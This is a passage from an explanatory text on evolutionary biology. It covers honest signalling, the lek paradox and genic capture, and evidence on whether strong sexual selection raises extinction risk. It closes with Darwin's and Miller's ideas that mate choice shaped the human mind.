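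Growing the feathers takes about 3 per cent of a male's daily energy, according to the University of Leeds, and displaying them takes more. The evidence on predators is mixed. *How conspicuous are peacock eyespots and other colorful feathers* (2019) reviews studies of predation and finds no sign that a full train makes a peacock more likely to be eaten. In one feral population, predators tended to take males with small trains, but in the Japanese flock the males they took had longer trains than the survivors.

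Comparisons like these cannot show how much a train harms a male, because the males differ in condition. People with large houses often have expensive cars too, although money spent on one is not available for the other. Similarly, a healthy peacock may have both a longer train and a better chance of escaping a leopard, even if the train slows him down. To test whether the train is honest, researchers would need to give strong and weak males trains of the same size and compare how much the trains harm each group. None of these experiments did that. They are evidence against the train being a heavy burden on movement, and so against Zahavi's original version, but they don't show whether a weak male could cheat by growing a large train without suffering too much harm.

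### Cheap signals that rivals keep honest

A signal that takes almost no effort to produce can still be honest if other animals' responses harm cheaters. Magnus Enquist modelled this in 1985 for animals that signal their strength before a possible fight. Suppose two weak animals that signal honestly each get, on average, half of a resource worth 10. A weak animal that signals strength takes all of it from an honest weak rival, gaining an extra 5. But if it meets a strong rival, it ends up in a fight and loses 8, when it could have withdrawn unharmed.

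If half of a weak animal's rivals are strong, bluffing changes its payoff by 0.5 × 5 − 0.5 × 8 = −1.5 on average, so it does better by signaling honestly. If only a quarter are strong, bluffing gains it 1.75 on average. Whether a signal is honest can therefore depend on how many animals in the population are strong. Strong animals don't have to care about keeping others honest, since they fight only because a rival has claimed the resource.

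The Princess of Burundi cichlid, an African lake fish, has a dark stripe on its face that it can quickly lighten or darken by moving pigment within its cells. Bachmann, Cortesi and colleagues (2017), in *Real‐time social selection maintains honesty of a dynamic visual signal*, staged contests between 20 pairs of fish matched for size and sex, and found that the losers' stripes turned pale. They then took other fish and darkened the stripe, lightened it, or handled the fish without changing it, and put each fish in front of a mirror. Fish attacked reflections with darkened stripes 2.6 times as much as reflections with unaltered stripes.

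The opponent in the mirror is exactly the same size as the fish, so the stripe is the main difference between treatments. But a reflection never retreats and cannot injure the fish. The result shows that an exaggerated stripe provokes attacks, but it is still unknown whether real attacks would harm a cheat more than it could gain by bluffing.

Paper wasp queens have black spots on their faces, and those with more broken and wavy spots tend to be larger and rank higher. *Paper wasps object to dishonest face spots* (Science News, 2004) describes how Elizabeth Tibbetts and James Dale changed the spots with model-aeroplane paint. Paint that preserved a wasp's natural pattern did not make fights worse, so rivals were not reacting to the paint itself. Tibbetts later altered how the wasps fought as well. Wasps that looked strong but fought weakly received more aggression than others. Those that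 looked weak but fought strongly received little aggression but had trouble getting rivals to submit. Wasps that both looked and fought stronger than they were had neither problem, which suggests that rivals respond to a mismatch between a wasp's face and its behaviour.

Evidence from survival in the wild is more tentative. The sociable weaver, an African bird, has a black bib that serves as a badge of status. *Disruptive viability selection on a black plumage trait associated with dominance* reports that birds with small or large bibs survived better than those in between, and attributes this partly to social conflict. Birds with small bibs may avoid fights and those with large bibs may win them, so birds with medium bibs may face the most harmful disputes. But no one altered the bibs, and the relation between bib size and survival varied greatly between years.

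## Why costly ornaments come to reflect overall condition

An honest ornament shows a female which males are in good condition, but her offspring inherit good genes from such a male only if condition is partly genetic. This matters most on leks, where females get no direct benefits such as food or a safe territory.

### The lek paradox

The lek paradox is that females on leks are still choosy even though choosing should no longer benefit them. If females pick the males with the best genes in every generation, those genes should spread until every male has them. A female would then save time and energy by mating with the first male she met.

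One way to resolve the lek paradox would be to show that the genetic variation has not run out. Traits closely tied to fitness, such as fecundity, usually have low heritability, but Rowe and Houle (1996) argue in *The lek paradox and the capture of genetic variance* that this is because the environment has large effects on them, not because they lack genetic variation. If females lay 100 eggs on average, with a genetic variance of 100 and an environmental variance of 900, heritability is only 0.1, but the genetic standard deviation is 10 eggs, a tenth of the average. That is about typical for such traits, and it is enough for selection to raise the average by about 1 per cent per generation.

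Pomiankowski and Anders Møller found in 1995 that ornaments have more genetic variation than comparable traits that are not sexually selected. Females therefore have genetic differences to choose between, but the finding does not explain what replaces the variation their choices remove.

### Rowe and Houle's answer

Fromhage and Henshaw's explanation starts with an ornament becoming costly. In their minimal model, a male's fitness is the amount he uses for display multiplied by the amount he has left for survival. Suppose a gene makes every male use 3 units for display. A male with 10 units has a fitness of 3 × 7 = 21, and a male with 4 units has a fitness of 3 × 1 = 3. A gene that makes each male use half of his units raises these to 5 × 5 = 25 and 2 × 2 = 4, so it spreads and display comes to depend on condition.

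Condition, in turn, depends on genes across much of the genome. An animal's resources depend on how well it finds food, digests it, fights disease and avoids injury, and a mutation that impairs any of these will usually leave it with fewer resources. Rowe and Houle had only indirect evidence for this dependence. Genetic correlations between traits such as survival and fecundity would be negative if animals differed mainly in how they divided their resources, because those that put more into one trait would have less for others. The correlations would be positive if animals differed mainly in how much they had. The measured correlations are mostly near zero, which suggests that both kinds of difference are important.

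A rough calculation shows why the number of genes matters. Suppose a harmful mutation arises in one in 100,000 copies of a gene per generation, and each mutation lowers an animal's fitness by 1 per cent. Mutation and selection balance when one copy in 1,000 carries the mutation, so one such gene provides almost no variation for females to act on. But if 5,000 such genes affect condition, the average animal carries 10 harmful mutations, with a standard deviation of about 3. If a female mates with a male carrying 7 harmful mutations instead of 10, her offspring inherit 1.5 fewer on average, which raises their fitness by about 1.5 per cent.

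Mate choice still removes variation in this example. If it doubled the strength of selection against each mutation, the average animal would carry 5 mutations instead of 10. But new mutations keep replacing the variation that is lost. Mutation need not be the only source of variation. *A Paradox of Genetic Variance in Epigamic Traits* (2015) notes that parasites and their hosts may evolve in cycles that keep changing which resistance genes are best.

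#### How much of the variation comes from condition

Rowe and Houle write the size of an ornament as

T = a + bC

where C is condition, a is the part of the ornament that does not depend on condition, and b is how much the ornament grows with each extra unit of condition. Different genes affect a, b and C. If these vary independently, the genetic variance of the ornament is approximately

V(T) ≈ V(a) + b²V(C) + C²V(b)

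with b and C at their average values. The middle term contains the genes for condition. Before females prefer the ornament, b is close to zero and these genes contribute almost nothing. As b rises, their contribution grows with its square. If V(a) and V(C) are both 1 and V(b) is zero, the result is:

| b | Variance from a | Variance from condition | Total | Condition's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
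| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0% |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 50% |
| 3 | 1 | 9 | 10 | 90% |

Rowe and Houle call this genic capture. Strong mate choice may use up the variation in a and b, because few genes affect them. It has less effect on the variation in condition, V(C), because selection already favoured good condition before the ornament existed.

Lande's equations hold the ornament's genetic variance, G, constant. Under genic capture, G rises as the ornament becomes more dependent on condition, so the ornament responds faster to selection. Rowe and Houle suggest that the ornament's covariance with preference, B, may rise too. Whether this makes a runaway more likely depends on B/G, and their model does not determine how that ratio changes.

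Pomiankowski and Møller had proposed a different explanation, that selection favours genes that make males more variable if each increase in an ornament brings a larger gain in fitness than the last. Rowe and Houle object that an ornament stops growing once further growth would reduce a male's survival as much as it increased his matings. For a male in a given condition, an intermediate size is then best, and selection favours less variation around it.

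### Testing whether ornaments depend more on condition

Researchers test whether an ornament depends on condition by changing the animals' condition and seeing how their ornaments respond. A link between ornament size and health in wild animals is not enough evidence, because a successful display might itself bring a male better food or territory. Researchers also need to measure ordinary traits for comparison, since a badly fed animal is usually smaller all over.

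Emlen and colleagues (2012), in *A mechanism of extreme growth and reliable signaling*, studied rhinoceros beetles, whose males fight with a forked horn that ranges from a small bump to two-thirds of the body's length. Well-fed animals have more insulin and related hormones in their blood, and these make tissues grow. The team injected larvae with RNA that reduced the activity of the insulin receptor gene, so their cells responded less to the hormones. The larvae were injected after they had stopped feeding but while their adult parts were still growing, so overall body size did not change. The treatment shortened horns by about 16 per cent and wings by about 2 per cent, and had no detectable effect on the genitals.

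This gives a possible physical basis for b. A horn whose cells respond strongly to insulin grows large in a well-fed male and stays small in a poorly fed one. Emlen and colleagues suggest that such a signal could be reliable even if it costs little, because a male in poor condition has too little of the hormones to grow a large horn. But a mutation that made horns grow at low hormone levels would break this link, so the mechanism is a better explanation of how horn size tracks condition than of why selection has not produced cheats. The horn is also a weapon, and the experiment did not test whether females use it to choose mates.

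Other exaggerated traits do not fit the prediction. Males of the fruit fly *Drosophila prolongata* have huge striped forelegs, which they use to strike rivals and court females. In *Strongly sexually dimorphic forelegs are not more condition-dependent than less dimorphic traits*, Perdigón Ferreira, Rohner and Lüpold (2023) reared 21 genetic lines on full-strength food, half-strength food and food with a fifth of the nutrients, then measured 12 leg and wing traits in over 3,700 adults. The poorest diet was severe enough to cut larval survival from 47 to 17 per cent. Males on this diet were smaller, but relative to body size, the upper segments of their forelegs were at least as long as those of well-fed males. The width of one hind-leg segment, which has no known role in courtship, was the only trait that generally grew more than in proportion to male body size. One possible explanation is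 that forelegs much too long or too short would make it hard for a male to walk.

Ordinary body parts may also depend on condition more than the beetle experiment suggests. In *The condition‐dependence of male genital size and shape*, Pennell, Sharma and colleagues (2024) changed the condition of *Drosophila simulans* through diet and inbreeding. Inbreeding exposes harmful mutations that usually have no effect in a single copy. Both treatments affected the size of part of the male genitals, but only diet affected its shape. A trait can therefore respond to diet without indicating much about its bearer's genes, so a diet experiment alone cannot confirm genic capture.

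The link between ornaments and condition can differ within a species. *Experimental data suggest between population reversal in the condition dependence of two sexually selected traits* (2025) reports that condition affected two ornamental traits in opposite directions in different populations. A female that relied on the same ornament in both populations would sometimes choose males in poorer condition.

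### The strength of the link across species

Animals in good condition generally put more into courtship and other signalling behaviour, according to Dougherty's *Meta-analysis reveals that animal sexual signalling behaviour is honest and resource based* (2021), which combined 228 studies of 147 species. The effect was small, and it varied greatly between studies for reasons Dougherty could not identify. Males in poor condition might have reason to display more, because they may not live to mate later, but they also need energy to survive. In the University of Liverpool's *Males ‘give up’ on trying to attract females* (2021), Dougherty suggests that they may save energy in the hope of recovering.

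Pollo, Lagisz and colleagues, in *Synthesis of nature’s extravaganza*, went further and combined data from 41 meta-analyses, covering 375 species and 7,428 separate results. They correlated how conspicuous an animal's supposed sexual signals were with several other measures:

| Measure | Average correlation | Share of variation explained |
|---|---|---|
| Attractiveness to mates | 0.33 | 11% |
| Favourable circumstances, such as better food | 0.26 | 7% |
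| Body condition, such as weight for size | 0.20 | 4% |
| Viability or quality of offspring | 0.16 | 3% |
| Immune or antioxidant capacity | 0.13 | 2% |
| Resistance to parasites | 0.12 | 1% |
| Own survival | 0.11 | 1% |

Nearly all the links are in the direction the theory predicts, but they are weak. Pollo and colleagues found signs of publication bias toward positive results for condition and for benefits to the animals and their mates, so some of the true correlations may be weaker still. However, many of the traits may not be sexual signals at all. Traits more strongly linked to attractiveness were also more strongly linked to condition, although the data for this comparison were scarce. Body weight and parasite counts are also only rough measures of condition in Rowe and Houle's sense, which lowers the correlations.

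Ornaments are most strongly linked to condition that depends on an animal's circumstances, which its offspring do not inherit. Their correlation with offspring viability is more relevant to good genes, but it could also arise because attractive males hold better territories or because females invest more in the young they have with them. To separate these effects from inheritance, researchers would have to give the offspring of attractive and unattractive fathers the same care. The evidence for good genes is also weaker than the evidence that attractive males have attractive sons, according to Prokop and colleagues' meta-analysis.

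Even a weak link could make some choosiness worthwhile. In the example with 5,000 genes, suppose ornament size has a correlation of 0.17 with freedom from harmful mutations. A male whose ornament is one standard deviation larger than average then carries about half a mutation fewer, and his offspring's fitness is about 0.3 per cent higher. This would not make up for the 1.3 per cent that a female loses by choosing in Day's example, but it would outweigh a loss one-tenth as large.

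### Looking for genic capture in the genome

In the 2000s, Tomkins, Radwan and colleagues complained in *Genic capture and resolving the lek paradox* that few researchers had tested the hypothesis rigorously and that the genetic basis of condition was especially neglected. Whole-genome sequencing later made a more direct test possible.

For *Molecular evidence supports a genic capture resolution of the lek paradox* (2019), Dugand, Tomkins and Kennington bred fruit flies for 14 generations. In four lines they bred only from males that had mounted a female in a mating trial, and in four others only from males that had failed to. They then sequenced flies from these eight lines and from three lines without selection on mating success.

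If harmful mutations cause most of the differences in mating success, the variants that reduce success should be rare. Breeding from successful males should make these variants rarer and so reduce genetic diversity, while breeding from unsuccessful males should make them more common and increase it. Diversity at a site with two variants is 2p(1 − p), where p is the frequency of one of them. A harmful variant at 8 per cent gives a diversity of 0.15, which falls to 0.04 if the variant drops to 2 per cent and rises to 0.32 if it reaches 20 per cent. If another process maintained the variation, for example if some variants helped males but harmed females, lines bred from successful males should lose diversity at some sites and gain it at others.

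Sixty-eight sites in the genome had diverged consistently between the successful and unsuccessful lines. Only three had more diversity in the successful lines. The rarer variants at these sites had also been less common than usual in the unselected lines, with a median frequency of 7.7 per cent, compared with 11.3 per cent across the genome. Consistent with genic capture, the sites did not belong to any particular group of genes more often than chance would predict, but 68 sites are too few to rule out that some groups were overrepresented.

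Diversity also falls by chance when fewer males father the next generation, so Dugand and colleagues considered whether this could explain the result. In their simulations, chance produced the result only when the successful lines also became much more different from one another than the real lines did. But each line had only 50 breeding flies per generation, and neighbouring variants are inherited together, so the 68 sites represent fewer than 68 independent changes. The trials also measured mating success, not the size of an ornament. They support the part of the theory that links mating success to genes across the genome, but do not show that a particular ornament reflects the effects of those genes.

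More recent experiments have produced conflicting results. Pointer, Nash and colleagues (2026), in *Sexual selection purges mutation load, but not overall genetic diversity*, found fewer harmful variants in flour beetles after 156 generations of strong competition for mates. But *Experimental Evolution Under Biased Sex Ratios* (2026) found that 28 generations with an excess of males did not speed up the loss of rare, probably harmful variants in bulb mites.

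Genic capture may also fail to preserve the genetic variation that female choice acts on. Hine, Chenoweth and Blows (2004), in *Multivariate quantitative genetics and the lek paradox*, studied several sexually selected traits together in the fly *Drosophila serrata*. Each trait can vary genetically while the combination that females prefer hardly varies, and they concluded that sustained sexual selection may be enough to use up the variation in that combination. *Quantitative genetics of breeding coloration in sand lizards* (2023) likewise concludes that genic capture is unlikely to maintain the genetic variance in the lizards' breeding colours. Genic capture may therefore explain some ornaments without resolving the lek paradox for every species.

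### How an arbitrary ornament becomes informative

Genic capture does not depend on why females first preferred an ornament. Suppose a sensory bias or drift makes them prefer long tails, and Fisher's process then lengthens the tails. At first b is zero, so tail length does not indicate condition. Once tails are long enough to be a burden, males do better if they grow them only as long as their condition allows. b then rises, and females that prefer long tails begin to get mates with fewer harmful mutations. This benefit was absent when the preference evolved, but it may keep the preference from disappearing if being choosy reduces females' survival or fertility.

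Rowe and Houle conclude that biologists cannot use an ornament's cost or its dependence on condition to tell whether it began as a handicap or through runaway selection.

Chandler, Ofria and Dworkin (2012), in *Runaway sexual selection leads to good genes*, observed displays come to reflect overall condition in populations of self-copying computer programs. Males began with no display, and the set-up did not tie display to viability, meaning how well a program survived and gathered resources. When females could evolve a preference, displays grew and became correlated with the viability of the males and their offspring. This happened even when large displays had almost no cost. Displays and viability had come to depend on some of the same genes, so a mutation that damaged one tended to damage the other.

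### Why an informative ornament can still do harm

In the minimal model of display and survival, each male's display exactly reflects his condition but halves the resources he can put into survival. Males with larger displays still survive better because they had more resources to begin with. As with the peacock's train, the small positive correlation with survival that Pollo and colleagues found is therefore compatible with ornaments that lower the chance of survival of every male that grows them.

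Male field crickets that call for longer attract more mates, but they also attract flies whose larvae live as parasites inside the crickets. A long call could be good evidence of a male's stamina and still be no safer for him.

A female may mate with a male that carries fewer harmful mutations and still have daughters with lower fitness. Some male bulb mites are fighters with a weapon, and others are unarmed scramblers. Łukasiewicz, Niśkiewicz and Radwan (2020), in *Sexually selected male weapon is associated with lower inbreeding load*, bred lines from each type and mated brothers with sisters for four generations. Female fitness fell less in the fighter lines, which suggests that fighters carried fewer hidden harmful mutations. Without inbreeding, however, females from the fighter lines had lower fitness than females from the scrambler lines, probably because some genes that benefit fighters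 harm females.

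## Whether strong sexual selection makes extinction more likely

Competition for mates can rid a population of harmful mutations, but it can also shrink the population. Males spend energy on display, attract predators and sometimes kill one another. If a few males father most of the young, the population loses genetic variation by chance and relatives mate more often. But if those males succeed because they are in good condition, genic capture implies that harmful genes disappear sooner and useful ones spread faster.

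The number of young usually depends on how many females survive and how many offspring each one has. Harm to females is therefore more serious than harm to males, because one male can often fertilise many females and a population may lose many males without producing fewer young.

### Why selection does not protect the population

Selection depends on how well individuals do compared with others in the same population. If longer tails halved the number of offspring each male had in the earlier four-male example, the covariance and the average in the Price equation would both halve, and the selection differential would still be 1.25. Selection would favour long tails just as strongly while the population shrank.

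*The stagnation paradox* illustrates this with the economist Robert Frank's example of elk antlers, whose value to a male depends on their size relative to his rivals' antlers. A herd of small-antlered males would have as many calves as a large-antlered herd and use less energy growing antlers, but any male with larger antlers would mate more often than his rivals, so his genes would spread. Extinction may later remove populations whose antlers have become a heavy burden, but it does not stop the antlers from spreading within them.

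### The Irish elk and evolutionary suicide

The Irish elk was a giant deer whose males grew antlers weighing up to 40 kilograms, the largest of any known deer. In a popular story, the antlers became so large that males could no longer hold up their heads or got caught in trees, and the species died out. Kokko and Brooks (2003), in *Sexy to die for?*, examined whether such "evolutionary suicide" could happen, which they define as evolution that drives a population to extinction in a constant environment.

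Suppose a large-antlered male gets M matings a year and lives L years, while a small-antlered male gets m matings a year and lives l years. Larger antlers spread only if ML > ml, or

M/m > l/L

If large antlers cut a male's life from five years to one, he must mate more than five times as often as a small-antlered male for selection to favour large antlers. If they cut it to six months, he must mate more than ten times as often. But as males become scarce, each one meets more unmated females and fewer rivals, so small-antlered males mate often too. The mating advantage M/m therefore shrinks as the lifespan ratio l/L grows. Antlers would stop evolving to be larger before there were too few males to fertilise the females, unless one large-antlered male could keep every female in the population to himself.

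This argument rules out the popular story, but the antlers could still have contributed to the extinction. Kokko and Brooks cite work by Moen and colleagues, who estimated the energy needed to grow the antlers and suggested that the deer could not evolve smaller ones fast enough when the climate changed about 10,600 years ago. A 1996 model by Tanaka, summarised in *Investigating Climate Change and Reproduction*, shows how such a delay could arise. After a rapid change, the old ornament no longer suits the environment and the preference for it adjusts only slowly, so the two together suddenly reduce fitness much more. Moen and colleagues' estimate shows that the antlers took a lot of energy to grow, but it doesn't show that the deer would have survived with smaller ones.

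#### When females bear the cost

Evolutionary suicide becomes possible when a trait that benefits males harms females. In Kokko and Brooks's example, a gene gives males five times the mating success but cuts the fecundity of female carriers by 70 per cent. The gene spreads until 59 per cent of animals carry it, at which point its advantage in males exactly offsets its disadvantage in females.

If a female without the gene has 1.75 daughters, the population grows by about 3 per cent per generation once the gene has spread. If she has 1.65, it shrinks by about 3 per cent per generation until it dies out, and the gene stays just as common throughout the decline. Kokko and Brooks say they don't know why such extinctions don't happen more often. Females may evolve defences quickly enough to prevent them, or the extinctions may be common but go unnoticed.

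Male deaths can even help a population. Kokko and Brooks model a population of island deer in which males eat 50 per cent more than females. The island supports about 223 deer of each sex if both die at the same rate. If males die at twice the rate of females, it supports about 319 females and 159 males, because the dead males leave more food. Sexual selection would reduce the population if it raised males' appetites by a larger factor than their death rate. *Sexual selection drives sex difference in adult life expectancy* (Staerk, Conde and colleagues, 2025) links sexual selection to how long males and females live, but a shorter male lifespan does not by itself put a species at greater risk.

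### Rare disasters, small populations and changing environments

A trait that males can survive with in ordinary years may kill them in a bad one. In another of Kokko and Brooks's models, a catastrophe kills every male with large antlers, and the population survives only if some males still have small ones. A mutation for large antlers takes hold about once every 100 years and needs a further 500 years without a catastrophe to spread to all males.

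Under these assumptions, the population lasts about three million years if catastrophes come every 50 years on average, because large antlers almost never have time to take over. If they come every 600 years, it lasts only about 1,600 years. If they come every 10,000 years, the first one will probably destroy the population, but it lasts about 11,000 years. Catastrophes are therefore most dangerous when the average time between them is about as long as large antlers take to spread.

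This model leaves out any genetic benefit of mate choice. It also assumes that less competitive males survive disasters better. Kokko and Brooks note that this assumption may be wrong, since males in good condition might grow smaller ornaments in hard years.

Martinez-Ruiz and Knell (2017), in *Sexual selection can both increase and decrease extinction probability*, simulated individual animals so that the costs and genetic benefits of sexual selection could act together. In many of their simulations, sexual selection made small populations more likely to die out and large ones less likely. QMUL's *Competitive males are a blessing and a curse, study reveals* reports that the costs dominated below about 50 animals and the benefits dominated above about 100.

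Small populations are vulnerable because all their males can die by chance in the same year. Suppose a population has eight males and each has a 50 per cent chance of surviving to breed. All eight will die in about 0.4 per cent of years. If display lowers each male's chance to 30 per cent, this happens in nearly 6 per cent of years. With 80 males, the risk is negligible at either survival rate.

Sexual selection can benefit a population by speeding up adaptation. In *Selective harvest focused on sexual signal traits can lead to extinction*, Knell and Martínez-Ruiz describe a modified version of the model in which each animal inherits a value suited to a particular environment, such as a certain temperature. The closer this value is to the current environment, the better the animal's condition. Males in better condition grow larger displays, and females tend to choose these males. If the environment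 keeps shifting in one direction, the males best suited to the new conditions father most of the young.

Knell and Martínez-Ruiz then simulated hunters removing the males with the largest displays. This did not make extinction more likely when the environment fluctuated at random. When the environment shifted steadily, selective hunting could wipe out populations that would otherwise have adapted, and it lowered the rate of change that populations could survive. Letting males breed before hunters could take them greatly reduced the risk of extinction.

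These results depend on the assumption that displays reflect condition, but Pollo and colleagues found that this link is weak on average. Knell and Martínez-Ruiz found that selective hunting still had an effect when the link was fairly weak, but mate choice would not help adaptation if there were no link.

### Extinctions among fossil ostracods

Most studies of living species use substitutes for extinction, such as falling numbers or conservation status. Fossils record actual extinctions, but palaeontologists can seldom tell males from females. Cytheroid ostracods, tiny crustaceans with a two-part shell, are an exception. Males have longer, narrower shells than females because the rear of the male's shell holds a large sperm pump and copulatory organs.

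In *High male sexual investment as a driver of extinction in fossil ostracods*, Martins, Puckett and colleagues (2018) measured the area of fossil shells and their ratio of length to height. They used a statistical method to sort each species' shells into two clusters, and took the more elongated cluster to be males. They then calculated sexual dimorphism in size and shape from the differences between the clusters. Males ranged from 20 per cent smaller than females to 30 per cent larger.

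The team followed 93 species through 71 samples from eastern Mississippi spanning 17.5 million years of the Late Cretaceous. They had direct measurements of dimorphism for 69 species and used averages from related species for the other 24.

A species can live on after its last known fossil, so the team used a method that ecologists developed for animals they mark and recapture. A record of 001101000 means that a species appears in the third, fourth and sixth of nine samples. It must also have been alive at the time of the fifth, even though it wasn't found there. The model uses many such gaps to estimate how often living species go unrecorded, and therefore how likely it is that the zeros at the end of a record mean extinction.

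Martins and colleagues fitted 576 versions of the model, varying which factors affected extinction, the origin of new species and the chance of finding fossils. They scored each version on how closely it fitted the data, with a penalty for complexity. Versions in which extinction depended on dimorphism had 99.3 per cent of the total support. The best version without that dependence had about a hundredth of the support of the best version overall.

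The predicted extinction rate was 0.64 per million years for the species with the highest male investment and 0.06 for those with the lowest. These rates correspond to a 47 per cent and a 6 per cent chance of dying out within a million years. The rates differ about tenfold, but most species lie between these two extremes.

The model accounted for each species' family and how widespread the species was. But the team did not know how the species were related beyond family, so the model may have treated close relatives as more independent than they were. A second set of samples from Alabama gave similar results, although it came from the same region and period.

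These results may be weak evidence about ornaments. Living cytheroids show no sign of courting or fighting with their shells. In one living genus, males that are large relative to females have larger genitals, especially the sperm pump. Shell dimorphism therefore probably reflects how much males invest in sperm and mating organs. This investment could harm the population by using up resources or injuring females.

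*Shifts in sexual dimorphism across a mass extinction in ostracods* (Martins et al., 2020) compared species from before and after the extinction that ended the Cretaceous. Species with very high male investment became much rarer, as the earlier study would predict, but so did those with very low investment. Most of the shift away from high investment came from changes within surviving genera, not from the loss of genera with high investment. These results only partly support the earlier study. They suggest that high investment was a disadvantage in the crisis, but that some lineages could reduce it and survive, which the Irish elk supposedly failed to do.

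### Experiments that separate benefits from costs

Laboratory experiments provide the strongest evidence that sexual selection can protect a population. Lumley, Michalczyk and colleagues (2015), in *Sexual selection protects against extinction*, kept flour beetles under strong or weak sexual selection for almost seven years. One experiment ran for 54 generations, with populations of either 90 males and 10 females or 10 males and 90 females. Another ran for 45 generations, with each female living with either five males or one.

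The team then mated brothers with sisters in each generation. Inbreeding exposes hidden harmful mutations, so families carrying more of them should die out sooner. Families with a history of strong sexual selection lasted 8.9 generations on average, compared with 6.3 for those with a history of weak selection. None of the 108 weak-selection families was still breeding after the tenth generation, while 8 of the 108 strong-selection families were still breeding after 20.

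The experiment measured the genetic benefit of strong sexual selection with most of the harms removed. Lumley and colleagues kept the theoretical effective population size equal under strong and weak selection, so strong competition did not cause more inbreeding before the test. During the test, each female had only one mate and no other males to harass her. The beetles' longer survival is good evidence that competition had removed harmful mutations, but a wild population would face the harms at the same time.

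The genetic benefit also does not appear in every species. Parrett, Ghobert and colleagues (2021), in *Strong sexual selection fails to protect against inbreeding-driven extinction in a moth*, ran a similar test on Indian meal moths after 19 to 22 generations and found no effect on extinction. The benefit may have needed more time to build up. *Male-benefit sexually antagonistic genotypes show elevated vulnerability to inbreeding* reports that lines with genes that helped males at females' expense were more likely to die out when inbred. Strong competition among males could make such genes more common even while it removed other harmful mutations.

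*Meta-analytic evidence that sexual selection improves population fitness* (Cally, Stuart-Fox and Holman, 2019) combined 459 results from 65 experiments in which researchers had changed the strength of sexual selection and let populations evolve. On average, stronger sexual selection raised traits related to fitness by 0.24 standard deviations. For the traits most relevant to a population's survival, such as female reproductive success and extinction rate, the gain was only 0.13, and under one of the two statistical methods used it was not clearly different from zero. Females benefited more than males, particularly under stress, but immunity became weaker. Cally and colleagues also found signs that small studies were more likely to be published if they showed a benefit, so the true averages may be lower.

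A recent mite experiment did the opposite of Lumley's by measuring the costs of sexual selection without the genetic benefits. Like the bulb mites described earlier, male soil mites are either armed fighters or unarmed scramblers. Pandey, Porwal and colleagues set up 16 populations, half with enough food for about 150 adults and half for about 40 (*Sexual Selection Associated With an Aggressive Male Phenotype Reduces Population Size*, 2026). They kept only fighter males in some populations and only scrambler males in others by repeatedly replacing newly emerged males with males from a separate stock.

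Populations with fighters were about 52 per cent smaller than those with scramblers. The team then kept all the mites at 40 °C for 90 hours. Large populations with fighters lost about 40 per cent of their adults, while large populations with scramblers lost less than 1 per cent. Small populations of both kinds lost about 42 per cent. The populations with fighters had not fully recovered 12 days later, though their females laid about twice as many eggs, probably because each had more food.

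Fighters seem to have done much of this damage by killing or injuring females. Kokko and Brooks consider this kind of harm the most dangerous, and it affected large populations as well as small ones. But no population died out, and the introduced fighters were better fed and bigger than the males they replaced, which may have exaggerated the harm. Constantly replacing males also prevented the mites from adapting through the success of the best males.

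### Wild species under pressure

Parrett, Mann and colleagues (2019), in *Sexual selection predicts the persistence of populations within altered environments*, found a benefit of sexual selection outside the laboratory. They trapped dung beetles in Borneo in old-growth forest, lightly and heavily logged forest, and oil palm plantations. They analyzed 34 species that dig tunnels under dung and live in the old-growth forest. In many of these species, males fight with horns.

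Horned species were more likely to persist in the altered habitats, and those with relatively long horns did better than those with short ones. Adam Mickiewicz University's *Sexual selection predicts the persistence of populations within altered environments* reports that only 11 of the 34 species remained in the plantations, and all 11 had horns. But species with relatively large testes, a sign of strong competition between the sperm of different males, were less abundant in the most disturbed habitats.

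The ostracod results also concern investment in sperm, so sperm competition may be worse for populations than fighting or display. Contests won by males in good condition could help a species adapt, while larger testes use up resources and may bring less genetic benefit. But the soil mites show that weapons can do a lot of harm too, especially when males use them against females. The beetle study compared species that differ in many ways, so horned species may have tolerated hot, open plantations for reasons unrelated to mating.

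Studies of birds have produced inconsistent results. Several found that introduced species in which males and females differ in colour were less likely to establish themselves on islands, but later studies cast doubt on this. Introduced populations often start with few birds, so the earlier finding, if correct, would fit Martinez-Ruiz and Knell's prediction for small populations. Morrow and Pitcher, in *Sexual selection and the risk of extinction in birds*, examined 1,030 species and found that extinction risk was not linked to mating system or to either of two measures of sexual selection before mating. *Sexually dimorphic swallows have higher extinction risk* found a higher risk among swallows in which males and females differ, and suggests that the direction of the effect depends on the ecology of the animals studied.

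Parrett and colleagues cite two studies of mammals. One found no general effect, and the other found a higher extinction risk in antelope, cattle and related species with larger horns. Hunting may partly explain the second result, because trophy hunters seek out males with large horns. These species could therefore be at greater risk even if their horns did them little harm before people began to collect them.

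## The hypothesis that mate choice shaped the human mind

Darwin and some later psychologists have argued that mate choice helped to produce the human mind, or at least the parts of it behind music, art, conversation and jokes. Few of the feathers, colours, calls and weapons described so far have much use outside the competition for mates, whereas human intelligence helps with almost everything people do. If the hypothesis is right, selection for display has at least once produced abilities of very general use.

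### Darwin's singing ancestors

Music puzzled Darwin because neither enjoying it nor making it seemed "of the least use to man" in daily life. Yet every people has music, and flutes made of reindeer bone and horn had been found in caves alongside flint tools. In *Descent of Man* (first published in 1871), Darwin noted that many animals call mainly in the breeding season, that one species of gibbon sings a whole octave, and that love is the most common theme of human songs. He concluded that our ancestors charmed one another with notes and rhythm before they could speak, and that language developed partly from this singing. He did not know whether males or females sang first. The philosopher Herbert Spencer held the opposite view, that music developed from the cadences of excited speech.

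Darwin also considered that musical ability might be a side effect of vocal organs our ancestors acquired for another purpose. Parrots can learn to whistle human tunes, but it would be rash to assume from this that they descend from a singing ancestor. He still thought our ancestors would have needed some sense of melody.

Darwin attributed reasoning and imagination partly to contests between males and partly to the struggle to survive. He believed that men had more of these powers than women, largely because lists of eminent artists and scientists contained more men. That comparison ignores women's lack of opportunity. Darwin also thought that sons and daughters inherit most traits equally, and wrote that otherwise men would probably have become as superior to women in mind as the peacock is to the peahen in plumage.

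### Miller's runaway version

The evolutionary psychologist Geoffrey Miller revived Darwin's idea that mate choice shaped the human mind in *The Mating Mind* (2000). Miller's *Precis of 'The mating mind'* argues that theories based on survival have failed to explain art, music, humour and much of morality and language, and that these abilities look like ornaments. Natural selection often leads unrelated species to similar, efficient solutions, while ornaments tend to be costly, elaborate and peculiar to one species. The human brain makes up 2 per cent of an adult's weight but uses over 25 per cent of the energy. No other living primate has one like it, and people show off its abilities when they court.

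In a 1993 doctoral thesis, Miller proposed a runaway process of the kind Fisher described, starting from a chance preference among ancestral women for creative men. He thought this might explain why brain size tripled in just two million years.

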